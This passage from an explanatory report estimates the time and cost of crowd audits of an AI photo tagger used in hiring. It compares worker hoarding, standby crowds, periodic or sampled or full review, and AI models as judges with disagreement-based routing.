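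Kucherbaev built a tool that used the finished tasks to estimate how long the slowest genuine worker would need. If a task took longer than that, the tool offered a copy to another worker. In five trials it detected every abandoned task and finished the job more than three times as fast. It also relaunched some tasks that workers were still doing, with a false-positive rate of around 10%, so the requester sometimes paid twice. This was one tool on one platform a decade ago, but the idea is simple enough to copy. It works only if spare workers are available, and there are none once all 100 recruiters have reached their limit.

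Other workers hold more tasks than they can finish. On Mechanical Turk, a worker can reserve up to 25 tasks (which Amazon calls HITs) at a time, and programs known as HIT catchers reserve them automatically. Xie (2023), in *Understanding the Use of HIT Catchers and Crowd Knowledge Sharing*, simulated 50 workers sharing 500 tasks. Each task took half a minute on average and returned to the platform if the worker hadn't finished it within a minute.

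The simulated crowd finished in 544 seconds when no workers used catchers and in 1,137 seconds when 20% did. The ten workers with catchers completed about 30 tasks each and the other 40 completed about five each, so a fifth of the crowd did 60% of the work. Xie's measure of how widely the work was shared fell from 89% to about 54%. It rose back to 88% when nearly every worker had a catcher, but the crowd was still slower than it had been without catchers.

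These figures depend on Xie's assumptions, including very aggressive catchers that try to grab a task every second. A real image-labeling job on Mechanical Turk had similar results at first. Workers let many reserved tasks expire or returned them unfinished, which left few for others. Workers with catchers left tasks idle for longer than workers without them, and their labels were generally worse and less complete.

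Hoarding affects how representative an audit is as well as how fast it runs. The developer may recruit a balanced crowd and still get most of the judgments from the few workers who have task-catching software. Xie considers a limit on tasks per worker the most direct way to spread the work. If each worker in the tagger audit can take only one task of 20 photographs, nobody can use a catcher to hoard tasks, although it may still help a worker get a task before someone else.

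### Smaller steps and standby crowds

Researchers tried to speed up crowd work by redesigning it long before anyone proposed this kind of audit. In *Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015), people did arithmetic, sorting and transcription either as whole tasks or as a series of small steps. The small steps took longer overall, but people made fewer mistakes and seemed to cope better with interruptions.

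The developer could split the tagger task in the same way, asking some workers whether a tag is stereotyped and others whether it matters in hiring. Both groups would have to look at each photograph. If the two questions took 20 seconds each instead of 30 seconds together, the work would grow from 36 hours to 48. With a general crowd, the developer could add 20 people and still finish in 36 minutes. But the split would also double the number of judgments to 8,640, which would make the shortage much worse with only 100 recruiters.

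The wait for workers to start is easier to remove. In *Crowds in Two Seconds*, Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues (2011) paid people a small wage to stay on call and respond as soon as a task appeared, which let them assemble a crowd in about two seconds. An audit before purchase doesn't need anything close to that speed, but it could matter for a system already in use.

A selected crowd is harder to keep on standby. Having five recruiters on call around the clock takes 120 person-hours a day. If all 100 shared the shifts equally, each would have to be available for 72 minutes a day, sometimes at night. At $12 an hour, the developer would pay $1,440 a day even if no photographs arrived. A lower rate for waiting would cut the bill, but fewer recruiters would probably agree to it.

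### A recent audit's timetable

In their crowd audit of AI agents, Alexander and colleagues paid each of their 500 participants $3, or about $19 an hour. That implies nine and a half minutes per person and about 79 hours in total. Spread over 8,010 choices, this is roughly 36 seconds per choice, including any time spent on instructions.

The average combines two different tasks. The August participants made half as many choices as the October participants, but explained them in writing. If people in both rounds took nine and a half minutes, a choice took about 57 seconds with a written reason and 28 seconds without one.

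If all 500 people had worked at the same time, they could have finished in ten minutes, but the two rounds were separated by the whole of September. The researchers may have planned the gap, so it isn't evidence that participants were slow to sign up. They were also recruiting English-speaking American adults, who are among the easiest people to find on Prolific. Still, a developer who saw only the figure of 36 seconds would badly underestimate how long such an audit takes.

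The researchers' own work took time too. Before the crowd saw any cases, two researchers separately checked whether each scenario made sense and whether its wording gave away the group under test. They discussed 40 scenarios because of the wording and dropped 26 of them, then dropped three more that didn't make sense, which left 506 of about 535. If each researcher spent two minutes per scenario, this screening would have taken about 36 hours of their combined time, nearly half the crowd's total working time. They also reviewed the pictures that illustrated each choice and sorted the written explanations by hand.

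More people could have sped up the crowd's part, but the screening depended on two researchers who knew what to look for. The tagger audit has similar stages. If preparation takes three weeks, the crowd two days, the review a week and negotiations with the vendor four weeks, the developer acts 58 days after the audit starts. Even if the crowd answered instantly, it would still take 56 days.

### Audits, samples and approvals

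The time to action also depends on when anybody looks. The developer could repeat the audit at intervals, have a crowd check a small sample every day, or hold back each photograph's tags until a crowd approves them. For a hiring system that receives 2,000 applications a day, with five judgments per photograph at 30 seconds each, the three arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Crowd's working time | Wages at $12 an hour | How long a new fault might go unseen |
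|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of 864 photographs every three months | 36 hours per audit | $432 per audit | Up to three months |
| Sample of 50 photographs a day | About 2 hours a day | $25 a day | About six days |
| Approval of every photograph | 83 hours a day | $1,000 a day | Not at all, if the crowd notices it |

The six-day figure applies to a fault that affects 1% of photographs. A daily sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one affected photograph, and the chance rises to 95% over six days. Rarer faults take proportionally longer.

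Crowds are well suited to periodic audits. The photographs are ready in advance and nobody is waiting for a particular answer, so a delay of a few days matters little. But keeping the same selected workers between audits may be difficult. CloudResearch's *Connect*, a marketing page for the company's crowd platform, advertises an 80% return rate for follow-up sessions. Even at that rate in every round, only 41 of the 100 recruiters would remain after a year of quarterly follow-ups if nobody who missed a round came back.

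Daily sampling is a better way to catch sudden changes, such as a vendor retraining its tagger. It needs only 250 judgments a day, which a general crowd can easily supply. The 100 recruiters, however, would all reach their limit of 20 photographs after eight days. The developer would then have to keep using the same people, and their habits would gradually become the standard. It seems more sensible to have a general crowd check the daily sample and a selected crowd judge whatever the general crowd flags.

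Crowd review is hardest when workers must approve each decision before it takes effect. Recruiters can perhaps wait an hour or two for tags, but a caller with jaw pain can't wait for a panel of nurses. The developer would also have to show real applicants' photographs to strangers, whereas an audit can use photographs of people who have agreed to it. A worker who approves tags but has no authority over the hiring system isn't the competent overseer described in European law.

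Even experts find it hard to check everything. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used AI agents to write software, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits before an agent began, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the results. They aimed to check efficiently rather than perfectly, and used shortcuts such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Crowd workers paid per photograph would have at least as much reason to hurry, and much less to lose if they missed a bad tag.

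Of those four kinds of oversight, a crowd can most easily help with reviewing results. It could also help set limits in advance, for instance by judging which tags the software should always block. The software can apply a list of blocked tags instantly to every new application, so this may be the best way for a slow crowd to influence fast decisions.

### AI models as judges

Using an AI model removes most of the wait for workers. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) used OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. On September 1, 2026, Yorke ran one version of the task five times and got 6,000 classifications without recruiting anyone, compared with 4,320 judgments in the tagger audit.

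A review can be faster without giving worse answers when the task is to apply a written rule. In the comparison by Nakamura and colleagues, recent models' answers matched those of trained students more closely than crowd workers' answers did. But a model's answer about what job applicants think of a tag is only a guess.

A developer might try to get round this by asking a model to answer as 100 different recruiters. This would fill every quota and finish in minutes, but it could hide disagreement within groups. In 48.6% of the 506 scenarios in Alexander and colleagues' study, all 20 simulated members of at least one group made the same choice, though the search for gaps between groups probably raised that figure. An audit needs to find out whether four in ten Black workers object to a tag, and a simulated crowd may well show all or none of them objecting.

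A less drastic plan is to let a model judge everything and send only the doubtful outputs to people. Deciding which outputs are doubtful is difficult. One method is to run several versions of the model and send people the items on which the versions disagree. Yorke compared eight versions, which differed in their instructions and in the form of the answer. Their accuracy, measured against labels from human coders, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but on 24.3% of the questions they did not all give the same answer.

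If people checked only those questions, they would review about 290 of the 1,199 that all eight versions answered. But on 191 of the other 908 or so, all eight versions agreed with each other and differed from the human label. Yorke's main version differed from the human labels on about 365 questions, so reviewers would never have seen more than half of these. Some of the human labels may be wrong, but a reviewer would have to see the questions to find out.

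Another method sends outputs to a reviewer when the model's own confidence score is low. Yorke counted how many outputs scored below a cutoff of 0.99, and the share ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% depending on the version. For the tagger's 864 photographs, that would mean reviewing anywhere from eight to 354. The share varied partly because the program in some versions could read the score before the model had reached its final answer. A developer could cut the crowd's work by 98% by changing such a detail, without making the tagger any safer.

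More recent models will probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but they can still make the same mistakes as each other, as 15 models did when answering questions about Colombian law. Checking a random sample of the undisputed answers is therefore essential. In Yorke's experiment, a reviewer who checked 50 of the 908 undisputed answers could have expected to find about ten that differed from the human label, more than enough to show that agreement between the versions wasn't a reliable sign that an answer was right.

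Routing could also make better use of a small selected crowd. The 100 recruiters can together judge each of 400 photographs five times, which would cover 354 doubtful ones and 46 chosen at random from the rest. The review might then take a day or two instead of three months. But 46 photographs, or about 23 from each group, are too few to measure how often the model misses an insulting tag. If it overlooked stereotypes of Black candidates more often than stereotypes of white candidates, the recruiters would probably see too few cases to notice.
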